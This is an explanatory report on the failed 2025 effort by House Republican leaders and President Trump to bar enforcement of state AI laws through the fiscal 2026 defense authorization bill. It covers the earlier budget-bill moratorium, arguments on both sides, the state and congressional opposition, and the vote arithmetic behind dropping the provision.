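# The failed attempt to override state AI laws through the 2026 US defense bill

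## Why did House leaders try to override state AI laws through the defense bill?

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives, backed by President Donald Trump, tried to stop states from enforcing their own artificial intelligence (AI) laws. They wanted to write the ban into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Governors, state lawmakers, attorneys general and AI safety groups objected, and congressional leaders left the provision out. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

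Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. Congress often preempts state rules by writing a national rule to replace them. A moratorium is a cruder form of preemption that bars states from enforcing their laws for a set period, with or without a federal rule in their place. Much of the dispute was about that difference. Punchbowl News, a Washington political newsletter, reported that some moderate Democrats and several conservative Republicans were open to national AI rules but would not accept a pause without them. The story is reprinted in *ALERT* (2025), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies.

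### The appeal of a must-pass bill

The defense bill appealed to House leaders because it nearly always becomes law. Congress had enacted one for 64 fiscal years in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), which also describes the process. Each chamber's Armed Services Committee holds hearings, drafts its own version and amends it in markup sessions. Each full chamber then debates, amends and passes its version. Negotiators, mostly members of the two committees, settle the differences in a conference committee or by trading drafts, and both chambers vote on the result. Members cannot amend a conference committee's report, so a member who dislikes one clause must accept it or vote against the whole bill. The bill for fiscal year 2025 ran to 794 pages and authorized $883.7 billion.

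AI preemption came up when House and Senate negotiators were already in what Mitchell (2025), in *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges*, called the endgame. Neither the House-passed nor the Senate-passed version contained it, as MacKenzie noted in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the measure. *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that leaders could write the language into the agreed text or offer it as an amendment when the bill reached the floor.

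Using the defense bill had a serious drawback because, like most bills, it needed 60 votes in the Senate, which meant winning over some Democrats. The leaders had avoided that problem earlier in the year by using the budget bill, but that attempt failed.

### The budget-bill moratorium

The first attempt began in May 2025, in the tax and spending package that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The version that passed the House barred states and local governments from enforcing, for ten years after enactment, any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The definition of automated decision systems covered any computed score, classification or recommendation that materially influences a human decision.

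The exceptions were narrow. States could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A second exception set out three conditions for other laws: the law's main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI, it put no substantive requirements on AI systems beyond those already imposed by federal law or by a general law that treated comparable technology the same way, and any fees it charged were based on cost. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so read literally, a law had to meet all three. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the measure, read it more generously. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that he said at a hearing that consumer protection laws that did not single out AI would stay in force. The House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

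In the Senate, the moratorium was subject to the Byrd Rule, which keeps mainly non-budgetary policy out of reconciliation, the procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States would have to hold off enforcing their AI laws to remain eligible for additional funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Sources disagreed about how much money was at risk. A July report in Insurance Journal (2025) described the condition as covering only a new $500 million fund, while the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, thought the wording likely covered the program's full $42.5 billion.

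Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. She soon abandoned it, saying the provision could "allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted with the majority once the deal had collapsed, as Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) noted, and kept promising to revive the idea.

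### From 17 November to the end of the Thanksgiving recess

The second attempt became public on Monday 17 November, when Punchbowl News asked Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, about technology policy in the defense bill. "We're still looking at trying to do that," Scalise replied, and recalled that preemption "got removed" from the budget bill. Time was short because House and Senate leaders hoped to agree on the defense bill before Thanksgiving, 27 November, and hold final votes in early December.

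Trump joined the push the next day, calling on Truth Social for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Axios quoted him promising to do this in a way that "protects children AND prevents censorship", while Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, quoted a different wording in which he warned about China and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Trump had made no direct public statement on the moratorium over the summer, as Duball observed in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

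By Thursday 20 November the drafting was well under way. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was leading the drive with Scalise, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) cited two Republican aides who said House leaders were pressing ahead. Part of the urgency came from the White House's other plan, a draft executive order that had leaked that week and now looked likely to be delayed. An order was also weaker than legislation. In Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said that Congress has the authority to preempt state laws and the president does not. Cruz acknowledged the pressure in the same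 article, saying "The president is pressing forward."

The argument continued through the holiday recess. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that House leaders wanted the moratorium in the bill at Trump's request. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025), relying on Axios, reported that Cruz and Scalise had meanwhile shown draft language around Capitol Hill. Scalise, Cruz and Trump all said on the record that they wanted preemption. Information about Sacks's role in the effort comes mostly from unnamed people.

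### The case for a single national rule

Two months earlier, at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 18 September, Thierer (2025) had set out the backers' argument at length in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*. Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, starts from interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the lead there so that states cannot put up barriers against one another. AI companies serve the whole country, so in practice they must meet the strictest state's rule. With almost 50 AI measures pending in California and more than 130 in New York, Thierer argued, those two states would end up setting policy for everybody. This reasoning also counters a favorite argument for state regulation, that states can serve as laboratories. If one large state's experiment binds companies everywhere, a state that prefers lighter rules never gets to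 try them.

Another reason was the cost of compliance. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending nationwide and warned of dozens of different definitions of terms such as "high risk" AI or a "consequential decision". Start-ups may not be able to pay lawyers to track them all, as large companies can, so Obernolte presented the moratorium as a protection for small firms. Some Democrats shared the worry. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed that state's AI law, asked Congress to preempt laws like it and endorsed a moratorium. The governors of Connecticut and New York also complained of a patchwork of state laws, though Thierer does not quote either of them backing a moratorium.

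The remaining argument concerned national security and competition with China. Thierer maintained that state officials lack the classified intelligence and technical expertise needed to judge the most advanced models, and that conflicting state rules would slow American developers while their Chinese competitors had only one government to satisfy. Congress has overridden state law for similar reasons before, including on airlines, railroads and medical devices. A historical review by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress had generally preempted state rules on new technologies to keep a national industry from fragmenting, to restrain outlier states, or to draw on federal expertise. Thierer's case for preemption uses all three reasons.

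This argument is stronger on principle than on the size of the burden. The figure of 1,000 refers to proposals, most of which never become law. TechCrunch reported that 38 states adopted just over 100 AI-related laws in 2025, and cited a study which found that 69% of them place no requirements on AI developers. The start-up argument fits Colorado's law, which covers businesses that only use AI for important decisions, much better than it fits California's safety law, which covers only large developers. Hall also thought it telling that companies unhappy with state laws had not challenged them in court as burdens on interstate commerce.

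It is harder for the backers to explain why their argument should lead to a moratorium. Thierer allowed that Congress could try one again, but most of his recommendations were more selective. He wanted Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models and mandatory bias audits, give federal bodies the job of overseeing frontier safety, and let states keep punishing harmful uses under general law. Obernolte's answer was that the longer Congress waits, the more state regimes it has to displace. He said state legislators feel "creative ownership over their frameworks" and had already obstructed a federal privacy law for that reason. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise wanted a "time out" while Congress worked out national rules. How persuasive this is depends on how likely Congress is to use the time, and it had passed very few of the hundreds of AI bills before it.

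### The companies and campaign groups behind it

Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules, according to *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Insurance Journal. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said publicly that China's streamlined regulation gave it an advantage. An earlier Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had supported a federal framework over state legislation. Supporting a federal framework is not the same as supporting this provision, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued publicly against the ten-year moratorium in June.

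The best-documented money came through Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes candidates who favor AI regulation. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. TechCrunch reported that the committee had raised more than $100 million, and that in the last week of November it launched a $10 million campaign pressing Congress for a national policy that overrides state laws. Only the $10 million went directly to that effort, because the larger sum was meant for elections. Nathan Leamer, who runs the committee's advocacy arm, Build American AI, said the group would support overriding state laws even without new federal AI protections, because existing law on fraud and product liability could deal with harms after they occurred.

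### What the provision would have said

Nobody officially released a text of the measure. MacKenzie noted that the public had seen no outline of its scope or length, and Adams found that its precise language was still unknown on 2 December. The California Attorney General's office (2025) wrote to congressional leaders on 21 November to oppose "reported efforts". *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) later described the measure as a ten-year block. That description matches the public text of the House budget bill, but no published NDAA text confirms it, and the other accounts describe narrower measures.

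| Version | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year block on state AI laws | Belanger, 3 December | No released NDAA text; same length as the House budget-bill moratorium |
| Preemption of "some" state laws, aimed at New York and California | Bloomberg Government, 20 November | Unnamed people familiar with the talks |
| A range of drafts, from language mirroring California's new AI law to limited preemption | Axios, on drafts of 20 November | Several unnamed sources, who said that everything was in flux |
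| Exemption from state AI rules for companies that accept federal standards in areas such as child safety | Insurance Journal, 20 November | Unnamed people familiar with the talks |
| A narrower measure that might leave states their authority over children's safety and transparency | TechCrunch, 28 November | One unnamed source |
| A narrow set of federal standards in place of state rules | Insurance Journal, 3 December | Proposals "circulating on Capitol Hill", with no document cited |

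These accounts may be compatible, since several drafts were circulating at once and the leaders had good reason to keep cutting the proposal back after the 99–1 vote. The evidence does not show which draft, if any, they had settled on.

### Three state laws under two versions

The practical stakes are easier to see in how particular laws would have fared if Congress had enacted either a blanket moratorium, in the words of the House budget bill, or the narrower version TechCrunch's source described, with carve-outs for child safety and transparency.

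California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they apply standards and best practices, file summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and report safety incidents. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The blanket moratorium would have let California keep the law on the books but not enforce it, so the state could not have penalized a company that published no framework. Neither of the moratorium's exceptions would have applied, because the law's documentation requirements are specific to AI models and its penalties are civil.

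A transparency carve-out would probably have preserved the duty to publish a framework. Whether the other duties survived would have depended on the drafting, because a confidential filing with a state agency is not obviously "transparency". A generous carve-out would also have spared California's best-known AI safety law, which is odd because Bloomberg's sources described the drive as an effort to prevent regulation in New York and California. A draft that mirrored California's law could still have served that aim by moving similar duties into federal law and ending the state's power to enforce its own.

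Colorado's SB 24-205 requires developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make consequential decisions about people, to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that follows the specific steps in the law is presumed to have taken reasonable care. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, by Senator Maria Cantwell, listed it among the laws that the budget-bill moratorium would block. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed the moratorium, but the text supports her reading. The narrower version would have done little for Colorado, since the law's central duty doesn't concern children or disclosure. The law was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026, though Thierer noted that Colorado's legislature had already voted to delay it.

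California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the user is talking to an AI and regularly remind the user to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. A blanket moratorium would have suspended the whole law, because it regulates AI systems directly and relies on civil liability. A child-safety carve-out would have saved the rules for minors. The suicide protocol also protects adults, and a narrowly worded carve-out might have saved it only for children.

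Under the opt-in version that Bloomberg reported, a company could have escaped all three state laws only by accepting the federal standards. How much protection people lost would have depended on what those standards required, which no public document describes.

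## Why did governors, state lawmakers and safety advocates object?

Opposition outside Congress began within two days of Scalise's 17 November remark and came from both parties. Most objectors wanted to protect state laws on chatbots, deepfakes, scams and discrimination. A smaller group, including former employees of AI companies, feared losing California's new rules on catastrophic risk from advanced models.

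### Republican governors

Ron DeSantis of Florida answered Trump's post within hours. In a statement that Quinlan reported, he called the plan "a subsidy to Big Tech". He said it would stop states from acting against online censorship of political speech, apps that target children, intellectual property violations, and data centers' demands on power and water. He also wrote that preemption "takes away our sovereignty", according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas wrote, "Drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities," in a post quoted by Fortune's *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (2025).

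Speaking to technology executives on 2 December, Utah Governor Spencer Cox said government should not tell companies how to develop AI, but that it becomes the state's business when they "give my kid a sexualized chat bot" (Cabrera, 2025, *‘States must act’*).

Sanders, Cox and 15 other Republican governors had already opposed the moratorium in the budget bill. On 27 June 2025, four days before the Senate voted on it, they signed a letter asking congressional leaders to remove it. DeSantis did not sign. The governors praised the rest of the bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", but said the moratorium would suspend sensible laws for ten years while the country waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI. They also complained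 that Congress was burying the measure in a larger bill without public debate.

### State lawmakers

On 24 November a bipartisan group of state lawmakers asked Congress to keep any preemption language out of the defense bill. They wrote about young people facing new risks online, older people targeted by AI-enabled scams, and workers and creators whose livelihoods AI was changing.

Accounts disagree about how many state lawmakers signed the letter. MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025) reported 280 on the day of its release. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which publicized the letter, gave the total as "over 290" but listed 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, which adds up to 280. Pluribus News' *State legislators say AI preemption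 would stifle policy innovation* reported nearly 300. Two days after the release, Werner's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Reject Nationwide Preemption of AI Laws* (2025) reported more than 300. Most likely, lawmakers kept signing and MacKenzie's party breakdown dates from the first count. Werner also wrote that all 50 states were represented, whereas MacKenzie counted 43.

Werner may have been thinking of an earlier letter. In June, 260 lawmakers from all 50 states had signed a letter opposing the budget-bill moratorium, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*. Of those, 130 were Republicans and 129 were Democrats. The November letter had about a fifth fewer Republican signers and more than a third more Democratic ones. Trump had publicly endorsed preemption six days before the November letter, which may have discouraged some Republicans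 from signing.

### Attorneys general

The next day the National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter signed by 36 attorneys general, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025) put the total at 35 states and the District, apparently counting the territories as states. Democrats Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Letitia James of New York led the effort with Republicans Derek Brown of Utah and John Formella of New Hampshire. The attorneys general of Florida and Arkansas did not sign, although their governors were among the loudest critics. Colorado's attorney general did not sign either, although the state's AI law was one of those most at risk of being overridden.

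The attorneys general asked Congress to reject a moratorium and work with the states on federal rules instead. They were concerned about scammers who imitate a grandchild's voice, chatbots that have inappropriate conversations with children or encourage self-harm, and software that landlords use to set rents. They also noted that 20 states had comprehensive privacy laws, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions.

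California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed the joint letter but had already written his own on 21 November. In that earlier letter, he put the state's new transparency and reporting rules for frontier models first among the laws at risk, and said their purpose was to guard against "AI-induced catastrophic harms". The published summaries of the joint letter do not mention that danger.

### The advocacy coalition

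More than 200 organizations signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter dated 19 November. Demand Progress is a progressive campaign group, and most of the other signers also lean left. The signers included civil-rights organizations such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, child-safety groups such as Fairplay and ParentsSOS, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Greenpeace. Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaign on AI safety, also signed. The letter is mainly about algorithms that influence hiring, housing, healthcare, policing and lending. It mentions cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological weapons in a single clause, at the end of a list of possible abuses.

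The AFL-CIO (2025), the federation of 64 unions, was mainly concerned about jobs. It wrote to House members on 20 November that employers were using AI to cut jobs and undermine workers' rights. Cities were concerned about local control. According to the National League of Cities' *NLC Voices Opposition to Preemption on AI Regulation in Upcoming NDAA Bill* (2025), local leaders should decide how far to accept both AI and the data centers that support it.

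On the populist right, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, used his podcast to attack both the measure and the attempt to pass it through the defense bill. He said people who wanted "a license to do nails" faced more regulation than the most powerful AI companies. The progressive groups, which agreed with Bannon on little else, also opposed the measure. NBC News quoted Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who co-wrote that state's AI safety bill, describing the opposition as "almost everyone against a few extreme tech billionaires".

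Polls partly support that boast. A YouGov survey for the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies found that adults opposed congressional preemption by three to one. The unions and the Demand Progress coalition preferred to cite a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development. That poll is less relevant, because a person could hold that view and still want the rules to be federal.

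### The whistleblowers' letter

Whistleblower organizations and seven individuals made catastrophic risk a central concern in a letter of 2 December, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). They cited chemical and biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and "power grabs". The individuals included former OpenAI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

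Their argument depends on California's SB 53, which protects employees who report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a rule. Whistleblower laws usually protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law, but few laws govern dangerous AI models, so a company can train or release one legally. Overriding SB 53 would remove its protection for these employees. Overriding other state AI laws would also weaken ordinary whistleblower protections, since employees would have fewer violations to report.

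A child safety carve-out, which some reported drafts may have included, would have met much of what Sanders, Cox and the attorneys general wanted, but it would not have addressed safety advocates' concerns about biological weapons. The advocates therefore had good reason to oppose preemption alongside groups with different main concerns, and also to worry about a compromise that satisfied those groups first.

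### Where the two sides disagreed

Both sides accepted that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Jackson said Congress could not "fail to create real safeguards and then block the states from stepping up", in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025). Nathan Leamer of Build American AI had argued that existing law was enough. The attorneys general partly agreed, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025) confirms that state consumer protection laws already apply to AI tools. The Demand Progress coalition answered that officials often cannot enforce general laws against a system whose workings they cannot see, so they also need AI-specific transparency rules. The objectors have the stronger argument where the harm is hard to trace,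 as when an algorithm screens out job applicants, while Leamer's position is stronger on plain fraud, which is illegal with or without AI.

Obernolte also feared that state laws would make a national one harder to pass, while Sanders expected that a moratorium would leave people with no protections because Congress would not act. In a June opinion piece quoted by The Daily Signal, she pointed to Congress's "glacial movement" on protecting children from social media and predicted that industry lobbying would paralyze it again. Congress's record on social media supports her prediction, but Obernolte could still be right that state laws make a national one harder to pass.

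The state lawmakers argued that state and local governments may be better placed than Congress or federal agencies to "respond in real time", as quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025). Backers of the override objected to the mass of differing state rules, which the investor Marc Andreessen called "a startup killer", rather than to the states' speed. Thierer also doubted state officials' expertise.

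The two sides were often discussing different laws. Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democratic state representative in Michigan, said in Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts* that every AI law her state had passed targeted harassment, deception or fraud, and that other states had similar bans. A start-up can obey a ban on sexual deepfakes in 50 states without hiring many lawyers. Thierer objected to bias audits and frontier safety rules, where definitions do differ between states. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) rejected the complaint altogether because other consumer industries already cope with varied state rules. Bonta observed that California was home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies despite its record of regulation. That is good evidence about the state's older privacy law but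 little evidence about SB 53, which had not yet taken effect.

DeSantis's appeal to sovereignty does not depend on any of these facts. If a state has the right to decide how companies may treat its residents, then some cost to those companies is an acceptable result of self-government. Thierer sees the same cost as one state imposing its preferences on the others, and better data on compliance would not settle their disagreement.

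The choice of bill was harder to defend. Bonta urged Congress to concentrate on national defense and the welfare of service members, and Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's technology center told Quinlan there was "no argument to be made that this has anything to do with defense". Walter overstated the point, because the backers did cite competition with China. But that reason for Congress to act would apply equally to a separate bill, which Trump's post had offered as an alternative. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit".

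The last complaint was about secrecy. Bannon accused the leaders of trying to slip the measure through "in the dark of night", and they never published a text. Defense bills are normally drafted in private at that stage, but neither chamber had included this measure in its own version of the bill.

The secrecy also made the objections less accurate. On 19 November the Demand Progress coalition warned that "this preemption language" would bar enforcement by state attorneys general, though nobody had released any text. Its letter, like several others, described something close to the summer's blanket moratorium. If the narrower drafts that reporters heard about were real, they would not have caused some of the losses the letters predicted.

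### Who would have accepted a federal standard

Among the objectors, Third Way, a center-left think tank, took the position closest to the backers'. In its *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* (2025), it called for a federal safety framework to prevent the most advanced models from being used for wide-scale harm, and said the framework should "eliminate the patchwork of state laws regulating AI developers". Under that proposal, California would lose SB 53, but states could presumably keep their rules on how other businesses use AI.

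Cox was also open to national rules. He said he would "much prefer" a Congress that could pass a bill, but that states must act if it could not. DeSantis also left room for a deal. In June 2026 he condemned preemption "without enacting a sensible federal framework" as an amnesty for Big Tech, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). The attorneys general offered to help write federal protections without offering to give up their own laws in return. James said every state should be able to enact and enforce its own laws.

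Others wanted federal law to set only a minimum. Bonta asked for "a floor, not a ceiling", and Public Citizen did the same in *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed preemption of stronger state laws in any bill. The whistleblower groups would not accept preemption even in exchange for the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which they badly wanted, because a right to report violations is of little use once the underlying laws are gone.

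In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that paired federal rules with three years of preemption. A safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State lawmakers also opposed it, although it would have let them pass general laws and regulate models after deployment, as StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reported. The governors were more willing to divide responsibility with the federal government. In November 2026, the National Governors Association called for a federal framework for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children, according to Stanciuc's *‘Humans must stay in control’* (2026).

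## Why was the provision left out of the bill?

House leaders gave up on the provision because too few members of either party supported it, and forcing it into the defense bill could have left that bill without a majority. Two of the four lawmakers who led the negotiations on the final text had opposed the provision in the first week.

### Resistance inside Congress

The senior Republican and Democrat on each chamber's Armed Services Committee negotiated the agreement on the fiscal year 2026 bill without a conference committee. One of the four, Democratic senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island, objected to the moratorium the day after Trump's post. Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states’ ability to regulate AI* (2025) reported that he would "absolutely" try to keep it out, because Washington had failed to write suitable AI legislation and the states had to take the lead. A person familiar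 with the talks called the measure a "red line" for Democrats. Reed expected the question to go to party leaders.

Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House committee, came out against the measure by the end of that week. "I'm going to be opposed to that," he told Politico, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. His reason was that negotiators customarily add outside measures to the defense bill only when the "four corners" of the responsible committees, the senior member of each party in each chamber, agree. On AI, one of the four was presumably Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, who had fought the summer moratorium.

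The same custom seems to have decided other disputes that month. A plan to repeal sanctions on Syria moved ahead once the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee dropped his objections. A housing bill stayed out after French Hill, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025). The custom did not bind party leaders. Speaker Mike Johnson removed fertility coverage for service members after both chambers and the Armed Services negotiators had approved it, though removing a clause is safer than adding one that the other party has called a red line.

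Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was the most persistent critic among Republicans outside the negotiations. He said the provision would stop states from fighting deepfake pornography and protecting children online, and that most of the states doing this work were Republican. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia objected on principle, saying "Federalism must be preserved" in a statement quoted by The Washington Stand.

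Democrats organized against the moratorium in both chambers. On 20 November, Markey and Warren (2025), the two senators from Massachusetts, wrote to their colleagues asking them to vote against the entire defense bill if it contained the moratorium. They argued that Democrats had "direct control" over the outcome. On 26 November, Representative Doris Matsui of California and more than 70 other House Democrats asked the leaders of both parties to keep the moratorium out. The House Democrats also opposed the executive order that the White House was drafting, but they did not threaten to vote against the defense bill. The Congressional Progressive Caucus surveyed its members and, with the support of a super-majority, made opposition its official position.

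Nine House Democrats led by Deborah Ross of North Carolina sent another letter on 3 December, after the House majority leader had already conceded. They warned that a moratorium would wipe out state protections for women and girls against AI-generated pornography, stalking and harassment, and said 44 states had deepfake laws that protected everyone.

### From the concession to the signing

On Tuesday 2 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said the White House was still looking for a version that "preserves states' rights". "Both sides are kind of dug in," he added, in Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. Later that day Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. He said the NDAA was a bill on which "you have to build a separate coalition", according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped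 From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025), and that leaders were looking for somewhere else to put the measure. Rogers told Politico, in remarks that Adams quoted, that the idea had "lost its momentum" and "doesn't have enough support".

The committees had planned to publish the negotiated text that Thursday, but disputes over other provisions delayed it until the evening of Sunday 7 December. It had no provision preempting state AI laws. The House passed the bill on 10 December by 312 votes to 112, and the Senate passed it unchanged on 17 December by 77 to 20. Trump signed it on 18 December as Public Law 119-60. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) gives these vote totals and the dates of passage and signing, but it dates the text's release to 8 December.

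The provision never appeared in any published text of the defense bill, so no member ever voted on it, but some reports gave the impression that Congress had voted it down. The Washington Stand wrote on 4 December that it had "appeared in the NDAA" and that the Senate had approved the bill that Tuesday after Republicans split over AI. The Senate did not take up the final bill until 11 December. PYMNTS wrote that leaders had to "strip" the provision from the bill. The 99–1 vote that many articles mentioned was on the summer's budget bill. Hawley chose his words more carefully, writing that the provision "should remain OUT", according to a report by The Hill reposted on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025).

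### The votes the leaders needed

Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. Even if every Republican had voted yes, the leaders would have needed seven votes from the Democratic side, or eight without Hawley. Markey and Warren could therefore have blocked the bill if 41 of the 47 Democrats and allied independents had refused to end debate. On 15 December, the Senate voted 76–20 to end debate on a bill without the AI provision (CongressDocket, *Motion to Invoke Cloture*, 2025). At least 23 of the 76 votes must have come from the Democratic side, and the bill would have stalled if 17 supporters had voted no instead.

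The House decides by simple majority, but Republicans could not pass the bill alone there either. They voted 197–18 for it and Democrats 115–94, according to Roll Call's *House votes overwhelmingly to pass compromise NDAA* (2025). With 424 members voting, the bill needed 213 votes, at least 16 of them from Democrats. Some of the Democrats who voted for it had signed Matsui's letter, including Don Beyer of Virginia and Debbie Dingell of Michigan (Congressional Record, 2025). Nobody can say how many Democrats would have switched over AI, but defeating the bill would have taken 100 of them if Republican votes had stayed the same.

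The vote on the rule, the resolution that sets the terms of debate, posed a more immediate danger. The minority party usually opposes the rule, so the majority must supply nearly all the votes. On 10 December, five Republicans withheld their support over other issues, including the bill's cost and aid to Ukraine. Four relented, and the House adopted the rule by 215 to 211. If two supporters had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the rule would have failed.

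Greene had shown in June that the AI issue could cost Republican votes when she said she would vote against Trump's budget bill because of its moratorium, according to The Hill's *Greene says she'll vote no on 'big, beautiful bill'*. She opposed the defense bill even with AI left out, because of its foreign aid, Fox News reported. With a margin this thin, though, a couple of other Republicans who shared her view of state AI laws could have stopped the bill from reaching a vote. Everett had reported on 1 December that congressional leaders would not let the AI fight stop the defense bill from passing.

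### Was it the wrong bill, or too late?

Scalise's explanation is weak if it means that AI policy does not belong in a defense bill. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the final version. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 has happened in the annual defense bill. But many of those provisions govern how the Pentagon adopts and uses AI, which the Armed Services committees can settle among themselves. Preemption would have changed the law for hospitals, landlords and chatbot companies. Scalise's remark about a separate coalition is more convincing, because the defense bill depends on Democratic votes and this measure drove Democrats away.

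A later deadline in 2025 would probably not have been enough to reach a deal. Less than three weeks passed between Scalise's first remark and the release of the text, and the leaders were on a holiday recess for part of that time. But negotiators had months to work on preemption in 2026 and still struggled. In June the White House and Senator Blackburn were discussing a deal on state AI laws, and sources told Axios that it was proving difficult (*The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*, 2026). The House and Senate remained far apart, and factions in the White House disagreed about how many state laws to override.

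### Republican divisions and the missing federal standard

Trump's support was not enough to get the provision into the bill, partly because Republicans were split. Even a united party would have been seven votes short in the Senate. Rogers's opposition probably hurt the provision more than Hawley's, because Rogers was negotiating the text and objected on procedure, which let other Republicans refuse without opposing Trump on AI. Some Republican critics had already softened their tone. When Adams asked about the renewed push, Sanders's office praised Trump's leadership on AI.

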